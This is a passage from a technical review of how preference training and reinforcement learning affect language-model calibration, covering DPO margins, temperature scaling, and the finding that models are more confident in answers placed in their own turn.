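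Once a log-linear model has reached its limiting direction, further training multiplies all logit differences by about the same factor. Temperature scaling would undo this, because it divides the logits by a constant. It removed 42 percent of the calibration error for the Tulu model and 57 to 60 percent for the others. Uniform inflation of the logits could therefore explain about half of the error, which is consistent with the margin account, but the inflation need not have come from growing preference margins.

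The experiment can't show how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose models that were poorly calibrated. Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well in their tests, so they used the Tulu version instead. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also chose aligned models with notable overconfidence. It is also unclear whether all four of Xiao and colleagues' models had preference training. They list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised training. If it had no further training, its 14 percent error arose without preference pairs.

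They also propose a theory of when a model can recover its calibration. The theory is based on a critical accuracy, the highest that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model below this threshold, in the "calibratable regime", can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above it will always have some calibration error.

They tested the second regime by also training the models to predict the text of the questions, with an added penalty on calibration error. The Tulu model's accuracy rose to 83 percent and its calibration error was 9.0 percent, which they interpret as a sign that it had crossed the threshold. The rise is surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions, and on ARC-Challenge both fine-tuned versions scored the same, 80 percent.

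The theory does not specify where the threshold lies, and Xiao and colleagues infer from the success of the fine-tuning that aligned models are below it. The calibration error in the table also has no such threshold unless something limits what the model can learn. A model that is right 80 percent of the time could keep all its answers, report 80 percent confidence in each, and have an error of zero. The theory describes a tradeoff in fine-tuning better than it explains why alignment harms calibration.

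### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained a separate copy with each method for 1,600 steps on data from the same seven tasks. The supervised copy learned the correct answers, and the GRPO copy received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. The DPO copy, with β at 0.05, learned to prefer the correct answer to a random wrong option or, for mathematics and trivia questions, to an empty string.

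Xie and colleagues measured confidence on multiple-choice tasks as the probability of the chosen option relative to all options. On mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative.

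| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the calibration error of the starting model. The abstract's statement that they degraded the reliability of confidence is true in comparison with supervised training. DPO also reduced the AUROC, almost entirely because of the mathematics task, GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average across the other six tasks hardly changed. An empty rejected response contains no mistake, so pairs that include one teach the model to prefer answering to not answering, which may explain DPO's poor result.

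The experiment is a weak test of whether DPO creates overconfidence, because the starting model had little room to become more confident. Xie and colleagues sorted its answers on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, into ten equal groups by confidence, and nine already had an average confidence of 1.000. When confidence is this high, the calibration error is close to the error rate and falls whenever accuracy improves, which is how Xie and colleagues explain DPO's lower calibration error. The log-odds of the answers could have continued to grow under DPO without visibly changing these averages.

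The DPO model was overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others. On trivia questions without supporting documents, the four least confident groups of answers had an average confidence of 0.000, yet 14 to 27 percent of those answers were correct. Margin growth could produce both errors, because the training data included pairs in which "Yes" or "No" was the correct assessment of an answer. A growing margin pushes the probability of "Yes" toward 0 or 1, depending on the question.

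Supervised training reduced the overconfidence, perhaps because its gradient is much larger for confident mistakes than for confident correct answers. On a question with two options, if the starting model gives the correct option a probability of 0.999, the supervised gradient on that option's logit is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. If the model instead gives it a probability of 0.001, the gradient is 0.999, about 1,000 times as large. DPO's initial gradient is β/2 = 0.025 in both cases, so DPO keeps raising confidence in answers the model already gets right and corrects confident mistakes no faster.

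This difference is present from the first step and does not depend on the long-run limit. Xie and colleagues give a more general reason: supervised training estimates the probabilities of outputs, while DPO estimates the probabilities of preferences. But supervised training can also widen margins without limit, so it does not guarantee calibration in the long run. The supervised run made only about one and a half passes over the data at 32 examples per step.

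In another comparison, ordinary DPO slightly improved on the supervised model's calibration. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.112 after supervised training and 0.101 after DPO. These errors are based on scores from verifiers and judge models, so they are not directly comparable with errors in answer probabilities.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

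Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a cause of overconfidence unrelated to how far training has separated two responses. They showed models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. They did this for all four options of each question, so three of the four answers presented as the model's own were wrong, whatever the model would have chosen.

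The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. Average confidence was 16 points higher as measured by the probability of "true", 18 points higher when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The table gives the average calibration errors:

| Measure | Base models | Tuned, own answer | Tuned, user's answer |
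|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Presenting the answer as the user's removed about half of the tuned models' excess error over the base models for the probability of "true", and 83 percent of it for stated percentages. On the verbal scale, it made the tuned models better calibrated than the base models. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and it added 8 to 11 points to GPT-5.2's calibration error in one test. Differences in wording may explain a small part of the effect, because the prompts for stated confidence asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

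Much of the overconfidence in these judgments can therefore be explained without margins. The same model gives both sets of judgments with the same parameters, so the difference must come from the prompt. Post-training may still have taught the models to express confidence in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that reward models tend to score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to express high confidence even if its margins stayed small.

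The own-answer effect explains much less about answer confidence, because a model choosing a letter on MMLU has not given an earlier answer. The finished models' error is 15.8 points higher than the base models'. The chat format accounts for 2.7 of those points, about a sixth, and post-training accounts for the other 13.1. The comparison does not separate the effects of supervised training, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. The own-answer effect may also have influenced Xie and colleagues' results on mathematics and trivia, where the model assessed answers in its own turn.

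### Calibration and margins in the same run

The closest experiments track calibration during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition problems. Average confidence rose during training, and a measure of overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that confidence became steadily worse at separating correct from incorrect answers as accuracy improved. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked methods designed to improve calibration. Their calibration error fell, but their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, got worse. A study of a long training run therefore needs to measure both calibration error and AUROC.

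These runs have no preference pairs, so there is no DPO margin to compare with the change in confidence. The cause may also be specific to reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that a base model's sampled reasoning almost always ended in a high-probability answer, so reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated alternatives to reward.

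No published experiment appears to track both calibration and margins throughout a long preference-training run. Such an experiment should start from a model whose confidence is not already close to 1, such as the supervised copy of Qwen3-4B. Several raters should label each preference pair, with only one label used for training and the rest used to measure preference confidence. After every tenfold increase in steps, researchers could record the margins, the log-odds of answers to questions unrelated to the preference data, and the model's stated confidence with the answer placed in each speaker's turn.

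A parallel run with IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin, would help to identify the cause. If growing margins make a model overconfident about facts, the DPO model should keep growing more overconfident after the IPO model's calibration has levelled off. If calibration worsens mostly in the first epoch under both methods, unbounded margin growth cannot be the main cause.
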